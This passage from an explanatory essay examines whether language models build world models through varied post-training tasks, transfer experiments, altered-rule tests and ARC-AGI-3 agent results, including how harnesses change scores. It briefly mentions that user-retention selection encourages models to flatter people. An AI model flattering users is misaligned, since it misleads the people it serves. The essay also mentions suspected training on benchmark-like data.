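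Pezzulo and colleagues add that a brain's first task is to support useful action, which needn't involve an accurate map of the world. Survival may therefore favour a cruder model than the theorems require of a competent agent. A tortoise that withdraws into its shell at every disturbance doesn't need to tell a fox from a falling branch. Pezzulo and colleagues also accept that a large and varied enough dataset might make agency unnecessary, although they suspect that learning only from human data would limit a system to what humans know.

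Their description fits pretraining better than reinforcement-learning post-training, in which a model's actions determine what it sees next. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued in 2023 that passivity is a matter of degree. A language model's outputs affect the world when people publish them or carry out the plans in them. The models mostly lacked a quick way to perceive those effects, which could reach the weights only when a later model was trained. A coding agent that runs a command and reads the output now perceives some effects within a single task. The agent can learn from these effects, but perceiving them doesn't make them good or bad for it, so the objection about needs still stands.

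### A network that depends on what it sees

Man and Damasio (2019) argue in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have its own overarching goal of self-preservation. Organisms pursue this goal through homeostasis, the regulation of the body within limits compatible with life. "Today's robots lack feelings," they write, as quoted in SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019). They mean that engineers don't design robots to represent their own internal state in a way that would let them experience it. They are discussing machines in general and robots in particular, but language models aren't designed to do this either.

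Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) tested a simple version of the idea in *Need is All You Need*. They trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits. Digits from 0 to 4 lowered the network's learning rate, which sets how fast it changes with experience, and digits from 5 to 9 raised it. At regular intervals, the network labelled a digit, simulated its own accuracy on recent images with and without the resulting change in learning rate, and "ingested" the digit only if the change helped. Meanwhile, the researchers repeatedly swapped the labels of two randomly chosen digits, so that, for example, every image of a zero counted as a nine.

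With no swaps, a network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate than the homeostatic network. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, or about one for every 100 images, the fixed-rate network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the homeostatic network continued to improve. The results were similar for images of clothing.

Man and colleagues attribute the advantage to vulnerability, but their experiment doesn't isolate it. In their published pseudocode, the learning rate moves in the direction implied by the network's own label, even if that label is wrong. Misreading a digit therefore never harms the network directly and affects only whether it tries a higher or lower rate. The comparison networks had either a fixed rate or one that drifted at random. A network that tested higher and lower rates in the same way, without needing any digits, might have done as well.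 The result shows that adjusting the learning rate helps when the rules keep changing, but not that a need of the network's own was responsible.

### Where failure can mean death

Andrej Karpathy's 2025 essay *The space of minds* compares the pressures that shape animals with those that shape language models. Animals must handle many kinds of task in a dangerous physical world, often against competing animals, and "failing at any task means death". A language model gets most of its training signal from imitating human text. Reinforcement learning then encourages it to guess what will earn reward on a task. Companies also compare versions on many users and keep the ones that bring people back, which encourages flattery.

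Karpathy expects language models to have uneven abilities as a result, because they are under much less pressure than animals to be generally competent. A model can be excellent at the tasks it trained on and still miscount the letters in "strawberry", because that mistake doesn't kill it. His claim is about how severely failure is punished as well as how many tasks there are. It is too strong if it means that every failure kills an animal, since predators survive many failed hunts. But some failures, such as not noticing a fox, do kill an animal, however well it does everything else.

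Staying alive therefore combines many tasks, severe penalties for failure, and a stake of the system's own. These don't have to occur together.

| System | Many tasks | Severe penalties | Stake of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animal | Yes | For some failures | Yes |
| Simulated robots that a designer culls | If the designer sets them | Yes | No |
| Homeostatic digit classifier | No | No | Intended |
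| Language model after post-training | Yes | Rarely | No |

An animal has to feed, flee and find its way home in the same surroundings, so these different tasks repeatedly test its knowledge of the same facts. If this variety of tasks produces a world model, the need to survive is only one way to supply it. The theorem of Richens and colleagues holds regardless of how an agent was trained, so survival has no special role in it.

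Severe penalties change which weaknesses a system can survive. Suppose one system always succeeds at 49 tasks and never at the fiftieth, while another succeeds 98 per cent of the time at all 50. Both have an average score of 98 per cent. If any failure is fatal, the first system always dies, and the second gets through all 50 tasks 36 per cent of the time. Training on average reward does not distinguish between them. Pretraining penalizes confident mistakes heavily, but a model can avoid most of that penalty by spreading its probability over several tokens, whereas an animal has to either flee or stay.

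Harsh penalties can also discourage learning. An animal that runs from every rustle may live a long time without learning which rustles come from foxes. Harsh penalties also leave a system that learns by trial and error with little to learn from. If a model succeeded at each of 50 tasks 90 per cent of the time and earned a reward only for completing them all, it would be rewarded about once in 200 attempts.

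A stake of the system's own is different from both. Man and colleagues point out that when a designer culls a simulated population, the culling means nothing to the simulated agents. The same is true of language models that developers withdraw after poor results. A stake could affect what a system learns by directing its attention to its own condition and giving it a reason to keep learning when nobody is grading it. But a system without needs could also learn to predict a machine's battery level or remaining memory if a developer wrote tasks that depended on them. Enactivists would answer that such predictions mean something only to the developer. Their disagreement with the theorists of task-based selection is then partly about what it takes for information to have meaning for a system, which the selection theorems' definition of a world model doesn't cover.

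## How varied post-training tasks are, and whether the gains carry over to new ones

An animal learns about its surroundings from its tasks partly because so many of them depend on the same facts. Whether a language model learns this way from post-training depends on which tasks developers choose and how many. Some developers publish counts of their tasks and environments. Separate experiments measure transfer, which is how much training on some tasks improves a model's performance on others.

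### Counting the tasks

The first large collections of post-training tasks were for instruction tuning. In 2021 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tuned a model called FLAN on 62 existing datasets, sorted into 12 kinds of task, such as translation and summarization. They held back one kind at a time and found that tuning on the others usually improved the model's performance on the kind held back. In 2022 Yizhong Wang and colleagues released Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of 1,616 tasks of 76 kinds. In nearly all of these tasks the model reads a text and gives one answer, so nothing it does affects what it sees next.

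*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists about 85,000 tasks for training agents by reinforcement learning.

| Kind of task | Number | Share | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions by searching the web | 50,275 | 59% | Real search tools |
| Fixing issues in code repositories | 24,667 | 29% | Real repositories |
| Mathematics, logic and data science with a code interpreter | 5,908 | 7% | Real notebooks |
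| General tool use | 4,417 | 5% | 1,827 synthetic environments |

Just over a third of the tasks involve writing code. The list covers only agent tasks, so it leaves out problems the model solves by reasoning alone and probably understates the share of mathematics in training as a whole.

DeepSeek used an agent to build the general environments automatically. The agent collected data on a topic in a database, wrote tools for using it, and created a simple task and a program to check the answer. It then made the task harder in stages. In one example, the model must plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou, and the price of the second night's hotel determines how much the traveller may spend on restaurants that day.

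Other developers count environments. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes a method that produced 1,000 environments, each with a database, for activities such as shopping, social media, finance and travel. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team used its trained world model to simulate about 4,000 environments for reinforcement learning, which improved agents on two benchmarks. An agent trained this way learns how the simulator responds, including any mistakes the simulator makes. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes AgentScaler, a project that built environments from 30,000 programming interfaces. It also reports that much of the work on turning existing tasks into environments concerns coding.

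### Many tasks, few transitions

A task tests whether a model knows a transition probability only if the model would do worse by getting it wrong. Suppose an agent must install a program that needs a file from a server, and the download sometimes fails. The agent can retry until the download works, so it will pass whether the server delivers the file 30 per cent of the time or 90. Training on ten thousand such tasks would teach a model to retry without teaching it how reliable the server is.

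A task could test whether the agent knows which is more reliable, this server or a mirror that works 60 per cent of the time, by making it choose one and allowing only one attempt. The either-or goals in the proof by Richens and colleagues work like this. With 50 attempts per goal, an experimenter can use six goals to find the threshold at which the agent switches its choice, halving the range of possible thresholds each time. If the agent is within the theorem's regret bound, the experimenter therefore learns more about the server from those six goals than from ten thousand installation tasks.

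The same reduction applies to a whole environment. The environment in the experiment by Richens and colleagues had 20 states and 2,000 possible transitions, so about 12,000 goals would be enough to recover all the transitions. DeepSeek's collection has seven times as many tasks, but they are spread over thousands of code repositories, the web and 1,827 synthetic environments, each with far more states than the one in the experiment.

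The tasks are also spread thinly. The synthetic environments average 2.4 tasks each, so most facts about any one environment can have been tested only once or twice, if at all. A model gets much more practice at whatever the environments share. Nearly every repair to a repository involves reading files, editing them and running tests, and a model that got these steps wrong would fail thousands of tasks. The search tasks share one environment, but searching the web doesn't change it, so a model can learn from them what a query is likely to return but little about actions that change things.

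Developers can also choose tasks based on what the tasks test. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's employees submit cases where the model failed, and an automated process recreates the circumstances as new training environments. Tasks collected this way are more likely to cover facts the model has wrong, but only those that mattered to someone's work.

### How many turns a task needs

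The theorems also require goals that the agent can't settle with its next step. Developers often report a task's length as the number of turns a model takes, each of which consists of issuing commands and reading the result. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) argues that this count reflects the model's habits as much as the task. For example, a model may check a folder's contents before every command when it could have written one script for the whole job.

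They define a task's depth as the smallest number of turns needed to complete it when the agent must read each turn's output before it can choose the next commands. This differs from goal depth, since a single script can achieve many sub-goals in order. To estimate a task's depth, they told two models that they had at most 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 turns, stopped them at the limit, and recorded the lowest limit at which either model passed.

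Researchers tested 734 terminal tasks from six public datasets. Of the 296 automatically generated tasks that a model could solve, 94 per cent needed no more than three turns. In two of the datasets, nearly nine in ten needed only one turn, so the model issued all its commands without reading any output. One of these two was TMax, whose developers had reported an average of 16.3 turns. Tasks that people wrote or reviewed were little better, with 11 of 105 needing five turns or more.

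If a whole turn counts as one action, even a myopic agent could pass a one-turn task. The agent must still know roughly what each command will do, because it can't check its work as it goes. But a model that passes without reading any output has learned nothing new about the environment during the task.

These figures probably make the datasets look shallower than they are. The researchers could estimate depth only for tasks that a model solved, and more than half of the 610 generated tasks in the sample went unsolved. An agent can also pass in one turn by correctly guessing how the machine is set up, even if it would have needed to check the setup first on a slightly different machine.

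Huang and colleagues produced deeper tasks by having an agent write each one in stages, carrying out each stage in real software before writing the next. Each stage included a step where the usual method fails for a reason that only running it reveals. The agent produced 105 tasks at about a dollar each, and of the 54 that one model solved, 44 needed at least 40 turns. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 47 per cent of the time and GLM-5.3-Flash 17 per cent. The gap at each stage was about half as large. Among runs that reached a given stage, Claude Sonnet 5.5 typically passed it 88 per cent of the time and GLM-5.3-Flash 74 per cent. Compounded over six stages, those rates give 46 per cent and 16 per cent.

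### Transfer to a changed rule

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared supervised tuning on example answers, as in instruction tuning, with reinforcement learning. Both started from the same lightly tuned model, which had 11 billion parameters and could read text and images. In a card game, the model had to combine four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give directions such as "north" and was then tested on giving directions such as "left" or "right". The prompt always stated the current rule. Other tests changed the images instead, from black cards to red ones and from New York to other cities.

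| Test | Before | After supervised tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game in text, new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation in text, new directions (steps correct) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Card game in images, red cards | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation in images, other cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

In every test, reinforcement learning helped and supervised tuning hurt. But all the supervised examples followed a single rule, so a model could reproduce them perfectly while ignoring the part of the prompt that stated the rule. The result shows that supervised tuning on one narrow task can make a model less flexible. It doesn't contradict FLAN, whose examples came from dozens of datasets with different instructions.

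Reinforcement learning also depended on supervised tuning. When Chu and colleagues skipped it in the card game, every run failed, because the model's rambling answers produced no useful reward signal. After too much supervised tuning, reinforcement learning couldn't restore performance under the new rule.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes the gap to the training data and tries to close it by filtering the examples used for supervised fine-tuning. It also notes that small models sometimes reason better after training on a stronger model's worked answers than after reinforcement learning.

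### Transfer to other subjects

Changing a rule leaves most of a task the same. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger change, from one subject to another. The study took 18 open models that others had trained with reinforcement learning and compared each with its starting model on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code, law, finance, medicine and fact-checking. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in the subjects a model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the rest.

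Individual models varied widely around these averages. One gained 30 points in the subject it was trained on and lost 23 elsewhere, while a larger version of it gained about 25 in both. Six of the 18 models improved outside their training subjects, and eight got worse within them. The models also differed in training method, data and starting point, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the training subject.

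Hu and colleagues therefore trained three copies of a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 40,000 problems each: one copy on mathematics, one on code and one on questions that need specialist knowledge. Overall, none improved significantly outside its own subject. Training on mathematics did help with code, but training on either mathematics or code made the model worse at the knowledge questions. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the kind of reasoning involved, since mathematics and code both proceed by strict logical steps.

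Their third model doesn't fit this explanation well. It improved at mathematics but got worse at the kind of question it was trained on. Many of those questions depend on facts, such as what a drug does. Rewarding correct answers teaches a model few new facts, but it may still encourage careful reasoning, which would help in mathematics.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

When gains stay close to the training tasks, it is unclear whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92 per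 cent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

In mathematics, code and problems with images, models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models on one attempt, but fewer when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. During one training run, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell. Reinforcement learning had made the model more reliable on many problems but unable to solve a few that it could solve before.

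Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest solvable problems and found at least one sound solution for most of those problems, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. In a small check on two competition problems, the base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions. The six reinforcement-learning methods they compared gave similar results. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, increased the number of problems a model could solve at every value of k.

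Whether an ability is new makes no difference to the theorems. If a model goes from 1 to 90 per cent success on a problem that the best agent always solves, δ falls from 0.99 to 0.1 either way. The finding is more relevant to where the knowledge came from. If the base model could already produce the solution, pretraining had supplied what it needed, and reinforcement learning made it produce that solution more often.

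The distinction is harder to draw for long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a base model gets each one right 80 per cent of the time. It will complete the task about once in 70,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly fail every attempt in a test that allows 256. If training raises its reliability to 98 per cent per step, it will succeed 36 per cent of the time. The model could already do each step, but it can now complete a task that it almost never completed before. Yue and colleagues studied problems with a single answer, and they suggest that reinforcement learning might go further with longer training and repeated interaction with an environment. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) replies that reinforcement learning can already add capacity beyond the base model if training follows a curriculum, an ordered sequence of problems.

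The way developers select tasks also favours abilities the model already has in part. DeepSeek, for example, kept only the synthetic tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

### Agents in unfamiliar environments

Two studies from early 2026 trained agents in one environment and tested them in others. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) used an online shop, a search tool, a crafting game, a simulated household and a grid world. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

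Agents transferred well to harder tasks within the same environment. After the larger model practised only the easier shopping tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. The theorem about many goals concerns this kind of transfer, between goals in one environment. The gain fits the idea that the agent learned how the shop works, but it could also come from learning the format of valid commands.

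Agents improved much less in environments they hadn't trained in, by an average of 3.3 or 3.4 points depending on model size, compared with 15 to 79 points in the ones where they had trained. Some pairs of environments showed larger gains. Training on search raised the larger model's shopping score from 28.6 to 47.1, because the agent learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request. Training in the grid world instead lowered that score from 28.6 to 10.3. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the agent came to rely on the list. But the smaller model got better at shopping after the same training, so this can't be the whole explanation.

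Training in a second environment didn't reliably make an agent better in other environments, because a new environment can teach a habit that is harmful elsewhere. Training in the shop alone raised agents' scores in the crafting game by 7 points, and training in one other environment after the shop brought the gain to at least 10. But the larger model scored 38.3 in the shop after training in the crafting game, and only 23.0 once it had also trained in the grid world.

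Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that agents mostly got worse in environments they had not been trained in. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in one of four environments: the online shop, the household, a science laboratory or Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Of 18 scores in other environments, 16 were lower than before training. The realism of the training environment made little difference to the size of the loss, and scores fell less after training on the abstract Sokoban puzzle than after training in the realistic household.

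Liu and colleagues think that environments preserve other skills better when they give the agent more to read and require longer plans. The correlation is weak evidence because it comes from only four environments, so they also ran an experiment in which they added irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to what the agent saw. Before training, one version of the model had an average success rate of 18.0 per cent in the three environments other than the shop. Ordinary training in the shop lowered this to 13.3 per cent, but training with the added details lowered it only to 17.7 per cent. When they tried the same change in two other training environments with this version, the benefit was much smaller.

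DeepSeek's comparison involves far more environments. Its researchers started with a supervised-tuned model and applied reinforcement learning only on the synthetic general tasks. The model improved substantially on three tool-use benchmarks whose environments and tools were not in its training. A model that had reinforcement learning only in code and search did not improve on them. The general tasks make up a twentieth of the full collection, so variety seems to have mattered more than quantity. But the general tasks resemble the benchmarks, because both require calling special-purpose tools. DeepSeek also did not test whether a few of the 1,827 environments would have worked as well.

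### Why the results conflict

Xi et al. and Liu et al. both used the online shop and the simulated household, so their results for this pair can be compared. Each cell gives the score in the second environment before and after training in the first.

| Study and model | Household, then tested in shop | Shop, then tested in household |
|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues, Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 15.3 → 21.9 | 13.2 → 23.1 |
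| Xi and colleagues, Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 28.6 → 34.3 | 26.6 → 24.1 |
| Liu and colleagues, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 34.4 → 15.2 | 25.8 → 10.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, same model with supervised warm-up | 38.3 → 30.5 | 21.9 → 17.0 |

Xi and colleagues give partial credit in the shop, while Liu and colleagues report success rates, so the direction of each change is more informative than its size. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because the 7-billion and 8-billion models are nearly the same size and moved in opposite directions on the shop. Their starting points differed more. Llama 3.1 had almost no success in the shop, so Liu and colleagues gave it a short period of reinforcement learning there before the experiment. Its later fall from 34.4 to 15.2 is therefore partly the loss of a recently acquired skill. Xi and colleagues started with models without this preparation, so any improvement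 in the shop was transfer.

Supervised tuning affected how much skill a model lost. Liu and colleagues tuned one version on records from the shop, the household and the laboratory before reinforcement learning. It kept its skills in those environments much better than the version without this tuning. But after reinforcement learning in the shop, its success in Sokoban, which the records left out, fell from 14.1 to 9.0 per cent, while the other version's rose slightly. Supervised tuning thus protects skills in the environments it covers but can worsen losses in others, which is a reason to make instruction-tuning collections broad.

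The effect of training on mathematics also depends on the starting model. Hu and colleagues' small model lost 1.8 points in other subjects after this training, while Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, gained 1.4. The small model had already learned from the worked solutions of a much stronger reasoning model, so it may have had less to gain from practising reasoning in general. Larger models weren't better at transfer in their comparison, and gains in the training subject grew more with size than gains elsewhere.

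Longer training tends to widen the gap between practised and unpractised tasks. In Hu and colleagues' mathematics run, the gap widened and then levelled off after one pass through the data. When Liu and colleagues doubled the length of training in Sokoban, the agent's improvement there nearly doubled, and it still kept its other skills better than agents with less training in the shop or household environments. How much an agent loses elsewhere therefore depends on the environment as well as the length of training.

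The choice of test can reverse a conclusion. After reinforcement learning, a model may do better than before when given one attempt but worse when given 256. An agent trained in a shop may seem general when tested on new shopping tasks and narrow when tested in a household. The tests relevant to the theorems give a model one typical attempt at each of many goals in one environment, and on these, reinforcement learning gives large gains over pretraining and instruction tuning. The controlled studies of breadth across environments use small models and at most five environments, while developers now train in thousands. Neither the two 2026 agent studies nor DeepSeek's comparison varies the number of environments while keeping the number of tasks fixed, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from variety itself.

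## How language models perform when the rules or the environment change

Practice on many tasks can make a model better at new goals in a familiar setting without preparing it for a setting that works differently. Richens and Everitt's causal theorem concerns agents that keep their regret low when the way their environment works is changed. The theorem covers decisions such as prediction, so whether it applies to a language model depends largely on whether training exposes the model to enough of these changes.

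### Which changes count

Richens and Everitt's theorem covers only decisions that leave the environment unchanged. Prediction meets this condition, so the open question for pretraining is whether the text contains the right changes. In reinforcement learning, the model can make changes and see their effects, but the theorem doesn't cover actions such as editing a file or playing a move, because they alter the situation the model faces next.

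Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns changes to the process that produces the data, such as hiding some of the agent's usual inputs. It does not cover changes of objective, so skill at following many different instructions is not evidence that a model meets the theorem's condition.

Suppose a company's database and website are each slow half of the time, and in 90 per cent of hours they are either both slow or both normal. An engineer slows the website on purpose, and someone asks a model how likely the database is to be slow too. If a slow database usually slows the website, the answer is 50 per cent, because slowing the website does not affect the database. If a slow website slows the database, the answer is 90 per cent. The company's ordinary logs fit both explanations, so a model could predict them perfectly and still have no basis for choosing between the two answers.

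### Learning about interventions from text

Besides routine logs, pretraining text includes incident reports, software release notes and scientific papers, which describe what someone changed and what happened next. If the engineers had slowed the website at random times and published the results, a model could learn the effect of the slowdown just as well from their report as from running the experiment itself.

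Text covers only the interventions that people made and wrote about, so to cope with a system nobody has described, a model needs a way to find out how it works. In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues showed that agents can learn to do this from records alone. They trained agents to imitate an expert that first experimented on a small causal system and then used its findings to reach a goal. The agents took no actions during training, but when allowed to act in new systems, they experimented too, and they discovered and used causal links that had never occurred in the training data. Language models trained only on next-word prediction could also apply such strategies if the prompt contained a few examples of experimentation with explanations.

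This partly answers Sutton's objection that a model can't learn from text what its own actions will do. A model can learn from text how to find out what its actions do, if it can act later. But the causal theorem concerns an agent that copes with a change without needing to experiment. An agent that is allowed to experiment after every change can start out knowing very little about the environment.

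Reinforcement learning lets a model practice experimenting, but only in environments that developers chose. Small studies of transfer to other environments found modest gains or losses. Tests under changed rules are therefore better evidence of how a model handles such changes than the list of its training tasks.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

One kind of test alters a task that models already do well and measures how far their scores fall. When the prompt states the change, the test is close to the theorem's setting, because the model has this information, can't retrain, and gives an answer that affects nothing else. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, 2023) did this for 11 tasks, for example by asking for sums in base 9 instead of base 10. Models such as GPT-4 could do some of the altered tasks, but did consistently worse than on the originals.

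Two studies from 2025 made smaller edits. For *MATH-Perturb*, Kaixuan Huang and colleagues changed 279 difficult mathematics problems so that each looked much the same but the original method no longer worked. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 16 points lower on the altered problems, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13 points lower. Some mistakes came from applying the original method without checking whether it still worked. In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Kai Yan and colleagues changed a single phrase in elementary-school problems and found that the performance of leading models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, could fall by 60 per cent.

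A model may score lower on an altered problem because the problem is harder, not because the model was reciting. Base-9 addition is harder than base-10 for most people, and the edits in *MATH-Perturb* were meant to make the problems harder. That explanation is less plausible for elementary-school problems with one changed phrase. All these models are far behind those of late 2026, so the size of the drops is weak evidence about current systems. Testing people on the same unfamiliar task makes it easier to tell whether the task is hard or the model is inflexible.

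### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, includes such a comparison. The player gets no rules and no stated goal (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). It sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The player has to discover what the objects are, what each action does and what counts as winning. Later levels combine what the player should have learned from earlier ones.

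The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and relied on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and creatures with intentions. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They published 25 of the games as demonstrations and kept 110 private, with mostly different mechanics. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only games that at least two people completed on first sight.

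The score rewards efficiency. If a typical successful first-time human player completes a level in h actions and the agent takes a actions, the agent scores (h/a)² on that level, up to a cap slightly above the human standard. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, an agent that matches the human on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 40 per cent, while one that finishes all five with twice as many actions scores 25 per cent. The score therefore can't be converted into the regret used in the theorems, which compares an agent's success with that of the best possible agent.

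When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts by those two later models, which did no better. They often noticed what an action did without working out the rule behind it. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 saw that one key turned a bucket and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined these actions into a plan for copying the target picture. The models also mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout and wasted moves following the wrong rules.

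In another game, Opus completed the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level didn't test that belief, so Opus could succeed while misunderstanding the game. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, and Opus never recovered.

Scores then rose very quickly. From September, ARC Prize reported results for two harnesses. A harness is the software that supplies a model's memory, tools and instructions. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, except for the official 2026 results of 4 December, which come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*.

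| Model | Listed in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize also reports that the model wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 had already translated some games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections. These written rules and equations are more direct evidence of a world model than the scores, because anyone can check them against the game.

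A model that can work out a rule from examples may still lack this ability. In ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test, a model infers a rule from a few given pairs of grids and applies it to a new grid. In ARC-AGI-3, the agent has to produce its own evidence by acting. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 but 5.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, and Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7 and 2.6 per cent.

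Training on similar games could explain part of the rise. The foundation believes this happened with its earlier tests, by accident or on purpose. When it tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the test's usual colour for each number, although the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor the test. Keeping games private prevents a model from memorizing them, but it doesn't stop a developer from generating thousands of games in the same style. A model with such training would still have to work out each new game's rules, but its score would be weaker evidence of how well it handles other kinds of environments.

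### The model and its harness

At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent in the Provider Adapter, a gain of 36 points from changing only the harness. OpenAI had noticed a problem with the harness in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see at most its last 42 frames, while a human takes about 50 actions on one level of a public game.

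OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and condensed old history instead of losing it. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the same games.

The two settings fix different problems. Dropping old frames loses information and can make histories that call for different choices look the same to the model, which raises regret, as Nayebi's theorem about memory shows. If the frames remain, discarding the reasoning loses no information about the game, but the model has to work everything out again before each move. More thinking per move doesn't make up for this. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, compared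 with 62.7 per cent in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied to OpenAI that a common setup without any provider's own settings keeps comparisons fair. Both positions are reasonable, because a common harness compares models under the same conditions, while a provider's harness shows what a model can do under the conditions it was built for. The choice of harness can change the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in the Standard harness and slightly behind it in the Provider Adapter.

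In the theorems, the agent is whatever turns a goal and a history into an action. Here the agent is the model and harness together, because in a long game the harness determines how much of the history reaches the model. If this combined system meets a theorem's conditions, the information about the environment must be somewhere in the system, but not necessarily in the model's weights.

Much of a system's competence at a new game can lie outside the model's weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry whose agents test guesses about a game with short bursts of actions and save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. The system trains no weights on the test games, so what it learns about a particular game is in its files and context. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. The weights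 still matter, since they hold the skill of proposing and testing rules.

How much credit the model deserves depends on what the harness supplies. The foundation released a harness that scores 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves, which requires no competence from a model. The Provider Adapter supplies only memory, with no game rules or advice, so the model must have worked out the rules and how to play for itself. TNW objects that the 99.9 per cent was scored by an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model, but it also notes that any developer can use the same features.

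Other harnesses give the model a method. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) introduced Schema, which makes a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what has happened and use it to plan. Schema scored 99 per cent on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8, using Claude Fable 5 for games on which Opus scored below 80, without changing either model's weights. The models found the rules, but people told them to work like physicists. Two months later, GPT-6 Astra wrote down rules of this kind without such instructions.

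A method designed around a few games may not help with others. Researchers at Duke University built a harness using three of the public games, and the foundation then tried it on the rest. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but left it at 0 on another. Scores under the Standard harness are better evidence that the models themselves have improved. The top score under that harness rose from 7.8 per cent in July to 81.2 per cent in November, and no provider's adapter could have caused the rise.

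### From a sample of changes to a causal model

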